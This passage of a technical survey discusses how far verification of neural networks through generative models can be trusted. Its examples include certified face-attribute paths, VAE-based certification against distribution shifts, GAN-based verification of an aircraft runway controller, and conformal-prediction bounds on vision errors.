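For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues proved that at least 32 of the 40 answers stayed the same along the whole path with each of four decoders. They also moved a face in a direction that adds a moustache, and proved that 30 of the 40 answers did not change. For "No beard", which was not among the 30, the verifier calculated that between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path kept the original answer. Random sampling could only have estimated this share, with some chance of error. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the verifier, called GenProve.

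These numbers are exact, but they apply only to one line through one decoder. A real photograph of the same person with their head half turned is almost certainly not on that line, and the proof does not cover it. Even the ends of the path are only the decoder's copies of the two photographs. The 83.5% is a share of the line, so it does not directly measure how often the detector would be right about real faces with moustaches.

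The proof also doesn't establish that the constant output is correct. The head-turning statement compares each output with the detector's output at the start, so it could certify a detector that wrongly classifies the head as bald throughout the turn. The true label may also change along the path. If adding the moustache also makes the face look older, proving that the detector's output stays "young" shows that the detector makes a mistake. For "no beard", the change in the detector's output on the last sixth of the path may be an error or a reasonable response to new facial hair.

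Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that one can check a detector with a trusted generator, check a generator with a trusted detector, or, trusting neither, check that the two are consistent. Without independent evidence about the decoder, the result can be read only as a consistency check.

### Replies from later work on verification

Later verifiers have kept the basic approach. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) finds the latent code of a real image and certifies a line starting at that code. It includes a lemma that the certificate is sound only if both the verification method and the chosen line are sound. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verifies whole regions of a VAE's latent space and trains the VAE on altered images as well as clean ones to cover more conditions.

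In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues certify classifiers against changes, such as fog or brightness, that a conditional VAE has learned from data. They admit that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that a failed proof comes with a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced a bad image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument.

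Inspecting counterexamples works well for catching false alarms, but it doesn't uncover legitimate images that the generator cannot produce. When a proof succeeds, there is no counterexample to inspect, so there is no sign that the generator cannot produce, for example, images of thick fog.

A theoretical result offers some reassurance. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) shows that if a conditional VAE is trained well enough, its outputs include a close approximation of the altered images it is meant to model. In the version that Wu and colleagues give, a real altered image x̃ has, with high probability, an allowed code z for which

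‖g(x, z) − x̃‖ ≤ β,

where x is the clean image and β is small. But a classifier can give different answers to two images that are very close together. To cover x̃ itself, the proof would have to include every image within β of each generated one. The result also says nothing about kinds of change that were absent from the training data.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, measured the gap between the legitimate images and those their generator could produce. Their controller is a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera image shrunk to 8 × 16 pixels. They trained a GAN to draw this image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two random numbers, then joined the GAN to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, so they could divide the possible positions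 and headings into 16,384 cells and work out where the aircraft could go from each. They proved that an aircraft starting on the runway, less than 10 degrees off course, would be close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stay there, as long as the GAN could draw every image the camera took.

To see how restrictive that condition is, they calculated the distance from each of the 10,000 training images to the nearest image the GAN can draw. Because the network is small, a verifier could find this distance to within a set tolerance, whereas Bau and colleagues had to rely on a search that might fail. The distances exposed one bad version of the generator, which seemed to draw only the stretches of runway between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that version would not have covered images that show the dashes.

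Katz and colleagues used a better version of the GAN and excluded its most extreme latent codes because they often produced faulty images. This narrowed the range of images the GAN could produce but hardly changed the distances to the training images. The training images all came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the group left other weather and times of day to future work. The distances therefore measure only how well the GAN covers its training conditions, which leaves its coverage of conditions such as rain unknown. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still found no established way to describe mathematically all the images a system might encounter in the real world.

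More recent work adds statistical checks. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) tests whether its model of the vision system is sound, then proves a lower bound on the chance of staying safe, and finally tests whether the model still fits in a new environment. It treats the soundness of newer photorealistic scene generators as an open question.

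*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist et al., 2025) bounds the error of the vision system instead of modelling the images. It uses conformal prediction, which in its basic form sorts the errors measured on a sample of images and takes a high one as the bound. With 999 measurements, the error on a new image from the same source has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the 990th smallest. A proof then shows what the autonomous system can do if the vision errors stay within the bound. The paper sets different bounds for different states of the system, because vision errors are larger in some states than in others.

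This avoids the need for a complete generator, but only for images from the same source as the sample. An attacker can choose the one image in a hundred that exceeds the bound, or make an image that the source would never have produced.
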